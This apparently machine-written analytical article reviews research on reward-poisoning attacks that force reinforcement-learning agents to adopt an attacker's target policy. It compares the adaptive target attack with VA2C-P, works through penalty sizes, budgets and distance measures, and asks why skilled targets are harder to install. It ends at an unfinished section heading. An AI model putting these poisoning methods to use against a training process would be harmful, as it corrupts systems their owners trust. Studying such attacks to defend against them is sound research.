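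The bonus can also make the target policy suboptimal in tasks where the victim's actions affect the length of an episode. An expert MountainCar policy reaches the flag in about 100 steps, and the episode otherwise ends after 200. With Δ = 3, each target action gives a reward of 2 instead of −1, so the victim gains reward by prolonging the episode. A few non-target actions that keep the car away from the flag could lose less reward than the extra steps add.

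The neighbourhood attack extends the discrete rule to continuous actions by dividing them into those within a radius r of the target action and those outside it. If r is large, the victim can choose whichever action inside the neighbourhood earns the most on the original task. A small neighbourhood is hard to find by trial and error, and every action outside it carries the same penalty. In HalfCheetah, if the target torques are all 0, about 8% of the possible actions lie within a distance of 1 of the target, and only about 0.1% lie within 0.5.

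Xu and Singh conclude that the neighbourhood attack does worse whatever the radius, but they tested only two radii. Their results support the argument for a sloping penalty but don't rule out that another radius would have done better.

### Experiments on MountainCar and HalfCheetah

Xu and Singh trained their MountainCar agent (double dueling DQN) for 240,000 steps and their HalfCheetah agent (TD3) for 600,000, and repeated each experiment ten times. They generated some target policies at random. To get medium and expert ones, they trained agents on the unpoisoned task and saved their policies along the way.

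A real attacker would need a similar source of skilled policies. The 2022 paper treated access to such policies as going beyond the black-box setting, because the attacker would need them before the victim's training began. The attack itself requires no knowledge of the environment, but acquiring a good target policy may require some.

The first set of experiments put no limit on the attack's total cost. With a large enough Δ, the mismatch was small for all three kinds of target, though the size of the effect varied between them. Reducing Δ raised the mismatch slightly at first. At very small values of Δ, the mismatch sometimes returned almost to the level of an unattacked agent, as one would expect if the target policy had stopped being optimal. The total cost didn't consistently rise or fall with Δ, because C = ΔTε and so doubling the penalty Δ lowers the cost only if it more than halves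 the mismatch ε.

Attacks are hard to compare without a cap on how much they change the rewards, because one may achieve a lower mismatch by changing them more. In the second set of experiments, Xu and Singh therefore gave every attack the same per-step limit, 3 on MountainCar and 50 on HalfCheetah, and stopped it when its total change to the rewards reached a fixed amount. The adaptive target attack still kept the mismatch low unless the cap was very tight, and it did better than both alternatives.

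The greedy attack failed on MountainCar because it ran out of budget early. The largest cap was 0.3 per step, or 72,000 in total, which allows 24,000 changes of size 3. The greedy attack changes the reward on every step, so it used up this budget in the first tenth of training. The adaptive target attack changes the reward only when the victim takes a non-target action, so the same budget lasts until the victim has taken 24,000 such actions.

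The manipulation wears off if training continues long enough after the attack budget runs out, but the speed also depends on the attack. A victim of the adaptive target attack has learned to avoid non-target actions, so it seldom tries them and is slow to discover that they no longer carry a penalty. The reward for the target action also stays the same. Under the greedy attack, the bonus for target actions disappears at once, and every new step contradicts what the victim learned earlier. In the training logs, the mismatch under the adaptive target attack rose late and slowly, and stayed below that of an unattacked agent. Under the other two attacks, it rose much sooner and sometimes ended up above the unattacked level.

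All these results measure how the victim acted on average during training. Xu and Singh chose this measure because learning algorithms don't specify which policy is final, and people select it by different rules. A low average is strong evidence that the victim followed the target policy for most of training, but an owner who keeps the last policy after a capped attack could get one that has begun to recover.

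The penalties were also large for these tasks. The limit of 3 on MountainCar is three times the size of the normal reward, and the limit of 50 on HalfCheetah is about four times what an excellent policy earns per step. An owner who inspected individual rewards on MountainCar would see values of −4 in a task where every genuine reward is −1. If the learner clipped rewards after the attack, as the original DQN does, it would turn the −4 back into −1 and erase the penalty.

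### Comparison with VA2C-P

Xu and Singh cite only one earlier targeted reward attack on deep reinforcement learning, Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison (VA2C-P), from *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. Unlike their attack, VA2C-P predicts how the victim will respond to each batch of training data and tailors its changes to that prediction.

VA2C-P intercepts a batch before the victim learns from it. It uses its own copy of the victim's policy to predict the next policy if the batch is left clean, then searches for a small change to the batch that would bring the next policy closer to the target. If the two predicted policies differ a lot, the victim is vulnerable at that moment and the batch is worth poisoning. An attacker with enough budget left to poison 20 of the next 100 batches would act only when the difference ranks in the top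 20% of those seen so far. For untargeted attacks, the attacker also trains a critic on the true rewards to estimate which changes would do the most harm.

VA2C-P requires more knowledge than the adaptive target attack. In its white-box mode, it reads the victim's network directly. In its "black-box" mode, it trains an imitation of the network on the data the victim receives, but the attacker still has to know which learning algorithm the victim uses. Neither mode requires knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

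VA2C-P suits policy-gradient learners such as PPO, which collect a batch of experience with their current policy, update the policy and then collect a new batch. An appendix to the VA2C-P paper extends the method to SAC, which learns from stored experience, and reports a significant drop in the victim's reward. Xu and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they describe VA2C-P as limited to on-policy learners like PPO. The SAC test was untargeted, and the attacker could alter each sample of stored data as the learner drew it. An attacker who must decide on each reward as it arrives, without waiting for a full batch, can't use the method as designed.

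VA2C-P succeeded in targeted tests on CartPole and LunarLander, which both have discrete actions. The target policy was to always go right. Behzadan and Munir's method of altering observations mostly failed on the same tasks, even with larger changes. A DQN agent takes the action it ranks highest, so a small perturbation can change its choice completely. But a policy-gradient agent samples its actions, so if a perturbation raises the target action's probability to 0.51, the agent still does something else 49% of the time.

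Xu and Singh compared the two attacks on Swimmer, where a PPO agent learns to make a jointed robot swim by applying continuous torques. They used the original VA2C-P code, which restricted them to target policies that give the same action in every state. They also modified their adaptive target attack to respect VA2C-P's limits, which apply to each batch instead of each step. The two attacks were about equally effective, but the adaptive target attack ran about 50 times faster.

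The 2022 paper reports a similar comparison between the action evasion attack and VA2C-P. Over 600 training episodes, action evasion took 135.7 seconds to compute and VA2C-P took 7,049.5 seconds, or 52 times as long. Action evasion also lowered the average reward per episode further, from 30.07 to 14.75, while VA2C-P lowered it to 25.49.

The difference in speed comes from the attacks' design. For a complicated learner such as PPO, VA2C-P estimates the effect of each reward by changing it slightly and simulating the victim's update again. One round of the search on a batch of 1,000 steps therefore takes 1,000 simulated updates. The adaptive target attack evaluates the target policy once per step and simulates no updates, so its running time does not depend on how complicated the victim's update is.

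The evidence on effectiveness is much more limited. It comes from one task and one learner, and the target policies were trivial. Xu and Singh call the comparison with VA2C-P unfair because VA2C-P has more information and their own attack was designed for different limits. VA2C-P can also alter observations or actions instead of rewards, and it did even better when it could choose the most vulnerable of the three for each batch.

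## What does the distance between actions change?

The adaptive target attack subtracts Δ times the distance between the victim's action and the target action, so changing the distance changes the attack. Researchers usually use the same distance to compute the mismatch, the score they use to judge success. In attacks on continuous actions, a distance often also determines which near misses count as hits. An attacker could use a different distance for each purpose.

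### Four ways to compare actions

Xu and Singh use the 0/1 distance for discrete actions and a scaled straight-line (Euclidean) distance for continuous ones. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), Rathbun, Lin and colleagues use only the largest error in any coordinate. A tolerance radius r turns a continuous distance back into a yes-or-no test, because every action within r of the target counts as correct.

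The table shows the result of applying each of these to two misses by a robot with six torques, each between −1 and 1, such as HalfCheetah. L is the largest distance between any two actions, which is √24 for this robot.

| Distance | Formula | All six torques off by 0.2 | One torque off by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0 if the actions are identical, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled Euclidean | √(sum of squared errors) / L | 0.10 | 0.20 |
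| Largest coordinate | largest error in any one torque | 0.2 | 1 |
| Tolerance radius of 0.2 on the largest coordinate | 0 if no torque is off by more than 0.2, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 |

The one-torque miss is twice as large as the other by Euclidean distance and five times as large by the largest difference in any coordinate. Rathbun and colleagues found the second measure the most effective for their purposes and the easiest to interpret.

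The largest-coordinate distance, halved so that it also runs from 0 to 1, is never smaller than the scaled Euclidean distance, and with six torques it can be up to √6 (about 2.4) times as large. An attacker who switches to it with the same Δ therefore never weakens the penalty on any action, but may raise the total cost. The learner also gets less guidance, because until the worst torque improves, improving the other five does not change the distance.

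### A throttle with five settings

Suppose a victim chooses one of five throttle settings, numbered 0 to 4, and the task ends after one step. Setting 3 gives a reward of 1.3 and the others give 1. The attacker wants the victim to choose setting 2.

With the 0/1 distance, setting 3 gives 1.3 − Δ under attack and the target still gives 1, so Δ has to exceed 0.3 for the target to give the higher reward. The attacker could instead take the order of the settings into account and define the distance between settings i and j as |i − j|/4. Setting 3 is then at distance 1/4 from the target and gives 1.3 − Δ/4, so Δ has to exceed 1.2. The table shows the rewards under both attacks with Δ = 2.

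| Throttle setting | 0 | 1 | 2 (target) | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Poisoned reward, 0/1 distance | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Poisoned reward, graded distance | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The target's lead over the next-best setting is 1.7 under the 0/1 distance but only 0.2 under the graded distance. However, the graded rewards rise towards the target from both sides, so a victim that has tried settings 0 and 1 could infer that it should go higher. Under the 0/1 distance, those two settings give the same reward, so the victim could not infer from them where the target is.

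Only some victims can use this information. A victim that treats the throttle as a number on a scale can follow the rise in reward from one setting to the next. A victim that stores five separate Q-values learns about setting 1 only by trying it, and doesn't represent setting 2 as adjacent. For this second victim, the graded attack is just a weaker signal, because a smaller gap between the best reward and the next best takes longer to detect when rewards are noisy.

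The graded attack needs four times the Δ, but it doesn't corrupt the rewards four times as much. No setting is more than half the scale away from the target, setting 2, so at Δ = 1.2 the largest change to any reward is 0.6, twice the change under the 0/1 distance. While the victim still chooses at random, its average distance from the target is 0.8 by the 0/1 distance and 0.3 by the graded one. At the threshold Δ for each distance, the attacker changes the reward by an average of 0.24 per step with the 0/1 distance and 0.36 with the graded one.

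The distance also affects how large the mismatch is when an attack fails. If the attacker uses the graded distance with Δ = 1, setting 3 still gives 1.05, and a victim that learns well will settle on it. The victim then never takes the target action, yet its graded mismatch is only 0.25, compared with a 0/1 mismatch of 1.

In some tasks, the attacker has little choice of distance. CartPole has two actions, so every scaled distance between them is 0 or 1. In MountainCar, coasting is midway between accelerating left and accelerating right. When the target is to coast, a graded distance with penalty size 2Δ gives the same penalties as the 0/1 distance with penalty size Δ. The two attacks differ only in states where the target is to accelerate.

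No known experiment varies the distance within a discrete-action attack. The thresholds above follow from arithmetic, and the effect of a graded penalty on a real learner with discrete actions is untested. The untargeted attacks by Xu and colleagues have an adjustable radius, but it has no effect when actions are discrete, and they varied it only for a TD3 agent on Hopper. As their theory predicted, a smaller radius made the action evasion attack less harmful, and a larger radius made the action inducing attack less harmful. In both cases, the change left the victim more unpenalized policies to choose from.

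### How steep a penalty do continuous actions need?

In the throttle example, Δ only has to outweigh a fixed advantage at a fixed distance. With continuous actions, the victim can move away from the target by arbitrarily small amounts, so the attacker has to outweigh the rate at which the advantage increases with distance.

The penalty still has to cancel the advantage of every other action over the target action. If ‖a − π†(s)‖ is the Euclidean distance before scaling, this requires

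(Q†(s, a) − V†(s)) / ‖a − π†(s)‖ < Δ/L

for every state and every other action. The left side is the average rate at which the Q-value rises between the target action and a. If that rate never exceeds K, any Δ greater than KL is large enough. In HalfCheetah, Δ = 50 gives a slope of 50/4.9, or about 10.2 per unit of distance, so the target policy is optimal if its Q-values never rise faster than that. Only increases matter, since a Q-value that falls away from the target helps the attacker.

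The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose the victim controls one torque, and its Q-value rises by 2 for each unit above the target. With a linear penalty of slope 3, any departure from the target is a loss, so the victim does best exactly at the target. A quadratic penalty of 5x², where x is the distance from the target, is almost flat near the target, so the victim does best 0.2 units above it. With a penalty that starts only beyond a radius r, as in Xu and Singh's less successful neighbourhood attack, the victim does best at distance r above the target.

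Even when the target is the best action, a learner may get stuck at another peak. This can happen if the Q-value rises steeply somewhere far from the target, even though its average rise from the target is modest. A penalty that is steeper than the Q-value at every point, not just on average, is enough to remove every other peak.

In *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization*, Tang and Agrawal (2019) trained policies on a one-step task whose reward had two peaks. A Gaussian policy, which samples actions from a bell curve around one value, got stuck at a worse solution in four of five runs. A policy that chose from 11 evenly spaced actions found the best reward in all five. They did not test an attack, but a poisoned reward with two peaks could trap a Gaussian victim in the same way.

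The slope condition can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose any torque above the target earns an extra reward of 1. The victim can then gain 1 by moving an arbitrarily small distance, and no finite Δ cancels that gain. Discrete actions don't have this problem. With finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest distance between two different actions and a largest advantage, so some finite Δ always makes the target policy optimal.

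### Discrete actions with an order or a structure

A finite set of actions can still have an order. Tang and Agrawal divide each torque into evenly spaced settings, called bins. With 11 bins, the settings are −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1. Six torques then have 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, combinations, but the policy chooses each torque separately, so it needs only 66 outputs. They got the best results with 7 to 15 bins. Fewer bins made control too coarse, and more bins made the training updates noisier.

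An attacker who applies the 0/1 distance to the whole combination would penalize a randomly acting victim on practically every step, as with exact matching of continuous torques. The attacker could instead use the share of torques in the wrong bin, which falls as the victim gets more of them right. The scaled Euclidean distance between the bins' torque values also falls as a wrong torque gets closer to its target, so the victim can learn which way to move each torque.

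| Miss | 0/1 on the whole combination | Share of torques wrong | Scaled Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One torque off by one bin | 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| All six torques off by one bin | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| All six torques off by five bins | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Finer bins don't necessarily require a larger penalty under the Euclidean distance. In the throttle example, suppose the reward rises in a straight line from setting 2 to setting 3 and the designer adds a setting halfway between each adjacent pair. The target's new neighbour has a reward 0.15 higher than the target's at a distance of 1/8, so the threshold is still 1.2. As the bins get finer, the required Δ approaches the value given by the slope condition.

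As with the throttle, the victim needs a way to use the order. A standard discrete policy discards it, because the network treats every wrong bin as equally wrong. Tang and Agrawal restore it with what they call an ordinal architecture. The network produces a number sⱼ between 0 and 1 for each bin j, and computes the score of bin i as

sum of log sⱼ for j ≤ i, plus sum of log(1 − sⱼ) for j > i

The scores of adjacent bins differ in only one term, while those of distant bins differ in many. An update that favours one bin therefore tends to favour its neighbours too. This architecture improved the results of PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, on ordinary control tasks. It should also make a victim respond more to a graded penalty than a standard discrete policy would, but this is inferred from the formula and has not been measured.

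Some action lists are too long for a victim agent to try every action. Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, trained agents with up to a million actions, including in a simulated recommender system where each action recommends an item. They use prior information to embed every action as a point in a continuous space. The agent's actor network outputs a point in this space, the algorithm finds the k listed actions closest to it by Euclidean distance, and the agent takes the one to which its critic network assigns the highest Q-value. The agent can then apply what it learns about one action to similar ones.

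An attacker could set the penalty according to how far the victim's action is from the target action in the embedding. With a million actions, a victim that tries them at random picks the target about once in a million steps, and the 0/1 distance gives every other step the same penalty. A penalty that shrinks as actions get closer to the target could guide the victim's actor towards the target's region of the embedding much sooner.

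The drawback is that actions with similar embeddings can have very different values. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that an action may have a much lower long-term value than its neighbours in some states, which is one reason they use the critic to choose among several candidates. The attacker has the most trouble when a neighbour has a much higher value than the target action. If the neighbour's value is 0.3 higher and its scaled distance from the target is 0.01, Δ has to exceed 30, compared with 0.3 under the 0/1 distance.

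Distance in the embedding may also fail to reflect how much the effects of two actions differ. In one of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' tasks, an action is a plan of up to 20 moves right or down through a grid. The embedding represents each move with two numbers, so two plans that differ in one move are equally far apart whichever move it is. But changing the first move shifts every later position on the path, while changing the last move shifts only the final one. An attacker who wants the victim to follow a particular path might do better with a distance based on how many positions the two paths share.

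### Which near misses count as success?

Continuous actions almost never match a target exactly, so researchers need another definition of success for them. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack that tries to maximize the probability of the exact target action when actions are discrete, and to minimize the distance from that target when they are continuous.

Other researchers still count whether each action matches the target, but allow a tolerance. In *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who replaces the victim's actions. They count the steps on which the victim's own choice falls outside a radius around the target action. This is the continuous counterpart of the count for a finite action list that Liu and Lai (2021) use in *Provably Efficient Black-Box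 Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*.

In Luo and colleagues' attack, the radius also determines when the attacker intervenes, because the attacker changes only actions outside it. They point out that a larger radius may make the attack easier. The victim is more likely to choose an action within it by chance, and the best policy that stays within it may perform better on the original task. This would widen the performance gap between that policy and the bad actions the attacker substitutes as punishment. But a larger radius also gives the attacker less control, as in the neighbourhood attack.

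A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the radius and the number of coordinates. The table shows how often an action drawn at random from the whole range would count as a success. The rates for Luo and colleagues' tasks are based on the assumptions that the tolerated region stays within the range and, for the two-number task, that the distance is Euclidean.

| Study and task | Numbers per action | Tolerance | Random actions that count as hits |
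|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, slider on a rail | 1 | 0.0625 | 6.25% |
| Luo and colleagues, vehicle on a plane | 2 | 0.31 | about 7.5% |
| Rathbun and colleagues, Hopper | 3 | 0.2 in every torque | 0.1% |
| Rathbun and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.2 in every torque | 0.0001% |

Rathbun and colleagues' target sets every torque to −1, the end of its range, so the tolerance extends in only one direction and covers a tenth of the range. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), another study of backdoors, uses a much stricter test. The victim has to output four consecutive actions of five numbers each, with all 20 numbers within 0.01 of zero.

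### Why mismatch scores don't compare across tasks

The average distance needs no radius, but the same value means different things in different action spaces. A victim that chooses uniformly at random from n actions matches any given target with probability 1/n, so its expected 0/1 mismatch is 1 − 1/n. This is 0.5 with two actions, 0.67 with three and 0.94 with the full list of 18 Atari actions. A mismatch of 0.5 would therefore be no better than chance in CartPole, which has two actions, but much better than chance in an Atari game with all 18.

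For continuous actions with a single torque, two actions drawn uniformly from the range −1 to 1 differ by 2/3 on average, a scaled distance of 0.33. The average scaled distance is 0.38 for actions with three torques and 0.40 for six, and it approaches 0.41 as the number of torques grows. The table compares these chance levels with the mismatches that Xu and Singh measured between unattacked victims and randomly generated target policies.

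| Task | Actions | Chance level | Measured without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 choices | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Acrobot | 3 choices | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Hopper | 3 torques | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 6 torques | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The discrete results are close to chance, as expected for target policies unrelated to the task. The continuous results are further from chance, probably because the chance level for torques depends on which part of the range the policies use. A victim that always outputs zero torque is never more than 0.5 from any target. If the victim and the target both set each torque to one of its two limits at random, the expected distance is about 0.65 with three torques and 0.69 with six.

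Equal scores can also result from different behaviour. With random target policies, Xu and Singh's attack reduced the mismatch to 0.11 in CartPole and 0.10 in Walker2d. The CartPole victim took the wrong one of two actions on 11% of steps. The average doesn't show whether the Walker2d victim missed every torque by about 0.2 on every step, or followed the target closely most of the time and strayed far from it on the rest.

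Dividing by the unattacked mismatch corrects for the different starting points. By that measure, the attack removed 79% of the mismatch in CartPole and 68% in Walker2d. But the CartPole figure still counts wrong choices, while the Walker2d figure averages the sizes of errors, so the difference doesn't show that discrete actions are easier to attack. Comparisons between target policies on the same task are safer because they use the same distance measure, though an unattacked victim may already act more like some targets than others.

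## Is an expert target policy harder to install than a random one?

Xu and Singh's 2023 preprint tabulates results by target for four tasks, and in all four the victim matched a random target policy more closely than a medium or expert one. The theory of reward poisoning seems to predict the opposite, because a worse target needs a larger penalty to become optimal. The two can be consistent, since the theory gives the smallest penalty that works, while the experiments measured how well victims learned under one fixed penalty that may already have been large enough.

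### How experimenters make target policies

Xu and Singh took the three grades from D4RL, a collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. A random policy usually performs badly, an expert policy performs as well as an efficient learning algorithm can achieve, and a medium policy falls in between. The table gives the total reward per episode of the medium and expert targets, and the algorithms that trained the targets and victims.

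| Task | Medium target | Expert target | Target trained with | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −156 | −101 | dueling DQN | double dueling DQN |
| Acrobot | −199 | −100 | dueling DQN | double DQN |
| CartPole | 220 | 500 | double DQN | dueling DQN |
| HalfCheetah | 5,947 | 12,766 | DDPG | TD3 |
| Hopper | 1,801 | 3,562 | TD3 | DDPG |
| Walker2d | 2,426 | 4,622 | TD3 | SAC |

The victim never used the same algorithm as the agent that produced its target. The same would usually be true for a black-box attacker.

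An attacker might want a skilled target because they care about only part of its behaviour. For example, a delivery robot could arrive on time and still take a route that passes a particular shop. The skilled targets in these experiments are ordinary good solutions with no such hidden purpose, so the experiments test whether an attacker can make a victim adopt one particular good solution instead of another.

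Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues instead trained their target policies on a changed goal. Their MountainCar target climbs the opposite hill, their HalfCheetah target runs backwards, and a third target holds a pendulum horizontally instead of upright. These policies need as much coordination as an expert's but score badly on the victim's own task. Coordination and score can therefore vary separately, whereas random, medium and expert targets differ in both.

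### The measurements

Xu and Singh report these results for the adaptive target attack, with the mismatch averaged over the whole of training.

| Task and Δ | Target | Mismatch without attack | Mismatch under attack | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, Δ = 5 | random | 0.68 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
| | medium | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.05 |
| | expert | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |
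| CartPole, Δ = 5 | random | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.55 ± 0.40 |
| | medium | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.06 | 1.15 ± 0.30 |
| | expert | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.10 | 1.20 ± 0.50 |
| Hopper, Δ = 20 | random | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 1.6 ± 0.2 |
| | medium | 0.54 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.01 | 3.4 ± 0.2 |
| | expert | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.01 | 4.2 ± 0.2 |
| Walker2d, Δ = 30 | random | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 3.0 ± 0.3 |
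| | medium | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 9.9 ± 0.6 |
| | expert | 0.54 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 9.0 ± 0.3 |

The cost column adds no evidence, because every entry, including its error range, is Δ times the mismatch under attack.

The random target has the lowest mismatch in each task. Its error range is well below those of the other two targets in Acrobot, Hopper and Walker2d, but the ranges overlap in CartPole. The medium and expert targets have similar mismatches. The expert target is slightly harder to install in Acrobot and CartPole, by less than the error ranges, and more clearly harder in Hopper, while the medium target is harder in Walker2d. In these results, skilled targets are harder to install than random ones, but difficulty does not rise steadily with skill.

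The attack also removed the largest share of the original mismatch when the target was random. In Acrobot, it removed 97% for the random target, 78% for the medium one and 73% for the expert. In Walker2d, it removed 68%, 34% and 44%, respectively.

If the target's grade made no difference, the random target would be the easiest to install in all four tasks with a probability of 1 in 81. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the sample of targets is small. The preprint lists one medium and one expert policy per task, so for those grades the error ranges show variation between training runs, not between targets of the same grade. Another expert Hopper policy with a different gait might be easier or harder to install.

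A higher average mismatch can also mean that the victim learned the target more slowly or that it kept making mistakes. Suppose an Acrobot victim acts at chance, with a mismatch of 0.67, until it learns the target and then follows it perfectly. An average of 0.02 would mean that learning took 3% of training, and 0.09 would mean 13%, but in both cases the victim would end training with the attacker's policy. A victim could also average 0.09 by learning quickly and then continuing to make mistakes in 9% of its choices, in which case it would not end training with that policy.

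Random exploration can't account for the 0.07 gap between the expert and random targets in Acrobot. If the victims explored equally often, exploration added about the same amount to both averages, and that amount was at most 0.02, the random target's whole average.

### Why theory points the other way

The penalty has to cancel the advantage of every other action over the target action, so any positive penalty is enough for an optimal target. Worse targets need larger penalties, as the four-cell chain of Zhang and colleagues shows. These values follow from the chain's rewards with γ = 0.9.

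| Target policy | Value from the start | Δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every cell | 0.9 | any positive amount |
| Left in cell 1, right elsewhere | 0.9 | more than 1.385 |
| Left in every cell | −1 | more than 1.9 |

The policy in the middle row scores as well as the optimal one, because an agent that starts in cell 4 and goes right never enters cell 1. Installing this policy still takes a large penalty, because the penalty has to work in every state. An expert's score depends little on what it would do in states it avoids, and a victim will visit some of those states before it has learned the target. A high-scoring target could therefore need a larger Δ than one would expect from its score.

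For a finite table of states and actions, the same pattern appears when the attacker may also raise rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that once the per-step limit B exceeds the threshold B₃, above which a fixed attack succeeds, the attacker can give the target actions a margin of 2(B − B₃)/(1 + γ). In the chain, B₃ is 0.132 for the policy that goes left only in cell 1 and 0.343 for the one that always goes left, so a limit of 0.4 gives margins of 0.28 and 0.06 respectively. The smaller margin makes the worse target harder to distinguish from other policies, so a learner with noisy rewards should take longer to find it.

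In Rakhsha and colleagues' setting, a bad target takes more poisoning to install but remains possible. None of this theory covers how long a neural network takes to learn a given policy once the penalty is large enough. If Δ was high enough for all three targets in Xu and Singh's experiments, the theory doesn't predict their order. It may not have been, at least in CartPole.

### Does Δ = 5 make a bad CartPole target optimal?

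The following calculation is based on the rules of the task and the attack and is not a finding by Xu and Singh. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step for at most 500 steps. With Δ = 5, the reward is −4 on each step where the victim deviates from the target policy. A victim that deviates on a share x of its steps receives an average reward of 1 − 5x per step, which is positive when x is below 20%. At 11%, the mismatch measured for the random target, the average is 0.45.

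Suppose the random target drops the pole after 10 steps. A victim that always obeys it earns a total reward of 10 per episode, while one that keeps the pole up for all 500 steps but deviates from the target on 11% of them earns 225. If the victim can balance the pole while deviating that rarely, the target policy is not optimal in the poisoned environment, and a good learner should disobey it. Balancing the pole for all 500 steps earns more than obeying as long as the victim deviates on fewer than 19.6% of steps, or about 18% if the learner discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99.

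Whether the victim can balance the pole with such a small penalty depends on the target. If the target always pushes left, the victim has to push right about half the time to keep the cart on the track. The resulting penalty averages 1.5 per step, so the victim gets a higher return by following the target and letting the pole fall. If the target mixes left and right pushes and loses its balance slowly, the victim might need to correct it only occasionally.

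Ignoring discounting, Δ = 5 is too small if and only if, in some state, one wrong push followed by a return to the target policy keeps the pole up for more than 5 extra steps. An experimenter could check this in the simulator by restarting from many states and counting the extra steps.

The measured mismatch of 0.11 ± 0.08 could mean that victims took some time to learn the target policy and then followed it, or that some kept the pole up by occasionally deviating from it. Episode length would distinguish the two, since in this example episodes would last about 10 steps for a victim that follows the target and up to 500 for one that balances the pole.

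The medium target has a similar weakness. A victim that obeys it gets a total reward of 220, so a victim that balances for 500 steps does better if it deviates from the target on fewer than 11% of those steps, or fewer than 2% with γ = 0.99.

A victim that follows the expert target earns 1 on each of 500 steps, the most any policy can earn, so any positive Δ is enough in the states the expert visits. Yet the victim's mismatch with this target was the highest of the three, at 0.24. Too small a penalty may have raised the mismatch for the random target, but it can't explain why the expert target was harder.

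The answer is different for Acrobot because its rewards are negative. Suppose the random target never swings the arm up, so a victim that follows it loses 1 per step for 500 steps. A victim that swings up in 100 steps, deviating from the target on 68% of them, loses 440 in total, including 340 in penalties. Without discounting, the victim should therefore deviate. With γ = 0.99, it loses about 279 by deviating but only about 99 by following the target, because later steps carry little weight. The measured mismatch of 0.02 shows that the victims followed the target. The discount factor can therefore determine whether a bad target is optimal under attack, and a black-box attacker doesn't know its value.

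### What might make skilled targets harder

The simplest explanation is that random targets are easy to imitate. If a randomly generated policy is a neural network with untrained weights, it may choose the same action across large regions of the state space. A victim can learn "always coast" in MountainCar almost at once, whereas an expert policy has to reverse its push each time the car changes direction. An expert CartPole policy switches between left and right pushes so often that two nearly identical states can require opposite actions, and a small error in the victim's network then produces the wrong one.

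Xu and Singh's results support part of this. All four tasks have continuous states, so a victim almost never sees the same state twice. If the target action in each state were an independent random draw, the victim could not use what it learned in one state to predict the target action in another, and the mismatch would stay near chance. Because the mismatch fell to 0.02 in Acrobot, the random target there must have had enough regularity for a network to generalise. The result may not hold for random targets generated in other ways, which could be the hardest of all to install.

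Results from the continuous tasks are also consistent with a nearly constant random target, but they don't establish it. An untrained network often outputs torques close to 0. In Walker2d, the unattacked victim's distance from the random target was 0.31, and uniformly random torques are on average about 0.28 from an all-zero target. The victim's distances from the skilled targets were 0.50 and 0.54, which are more likely if skilled walkers use torques near their limits.

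Another possible cause is the set of states that each target visits. An agent that follows a bad CartPole policy soon drops the pole and restarts, so it keeps returning to the same few situations. In 100,000 steps it could see 10,000 episodes of 10 steps each, compared with 200 episodes for an expert. A bad Hopper policy also falls near the start. To copy an expert gait, the victim has to learn the right torques for the middle of a run, which it reaches only after it has learned to stay upright. It therefore visits the relevant states late, as in Zhang and colleagues' chain when the agent has to reach a distant cell.

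Episode length may also matter through the rewards. A CartPole victim that still acts at random deviates from the target on half its steps and loses 1.5 per step, so it does better by letting the pole fall quickly. Following a bad target also drops the pole, so it doesn't conflict with ending the episode early. Following an expert target does conflict with it until the victim deviates on fewer than 20% of its steps. Victims with medium and expert targets deviated on an average of 23% and 24% of their steps, so they lost 0.15 to 0.20 per step over training as a whole. Similarly, the Hopper expert earns about 3.6 per step over a 1,000-step episode, while the average penalty for the victim with that target was 4.2.

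Acrobot provides evidence that this is not the whole explanation. The expert ends an Acrobot episode early by raising the arm to a set height. Ending the episode also stops the penalties, which gives the victim an incentive to move towards the expert target policy and away from the random one, but the random one was still much easier to install.

Similarity among good policies should also make skilled targets easier to install. Without an attack, the Acrobot victim deviated from the random target on 68% of steps, which is about chance, but from the expert target on only 33%, because it had learned the original task. Xu and Singh saw in their training logs that unattacked MountainCar and HalfCheetah agents also moved closer to medium and expert targets over time, and they suggest that high-performing policies have something in common. Ordinary training therefore already moves the victim towards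 a skilled target, and whatever makes such targets harder to install has to outweigh that advantage.

The head start is less obvious in Hopper and Walker2d, where the unattacked victim was farther from the skilled targets than from the random one. Two good walkers can have different gaits, or the same gait with the legs out of phase. The original reward then encourages the victim to improve its own gait while the penalty pushes it towards another. A medium target has the added disadvantage that a better policy would earn more of the original reward, which might be why it was the hardest target in Walker2d. The order was reversed in Hopper, though, so this is at best one influence among several.

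Ease of imitation seems the most likely main cause, since it applies in all four tasks and doesn't depend on how episodes end. The evidence is indirect because Xu and Singh set out to show that the attack works on a range of targets, and they changed the score, complexity and visited states together.

### An experiment to separate the causes

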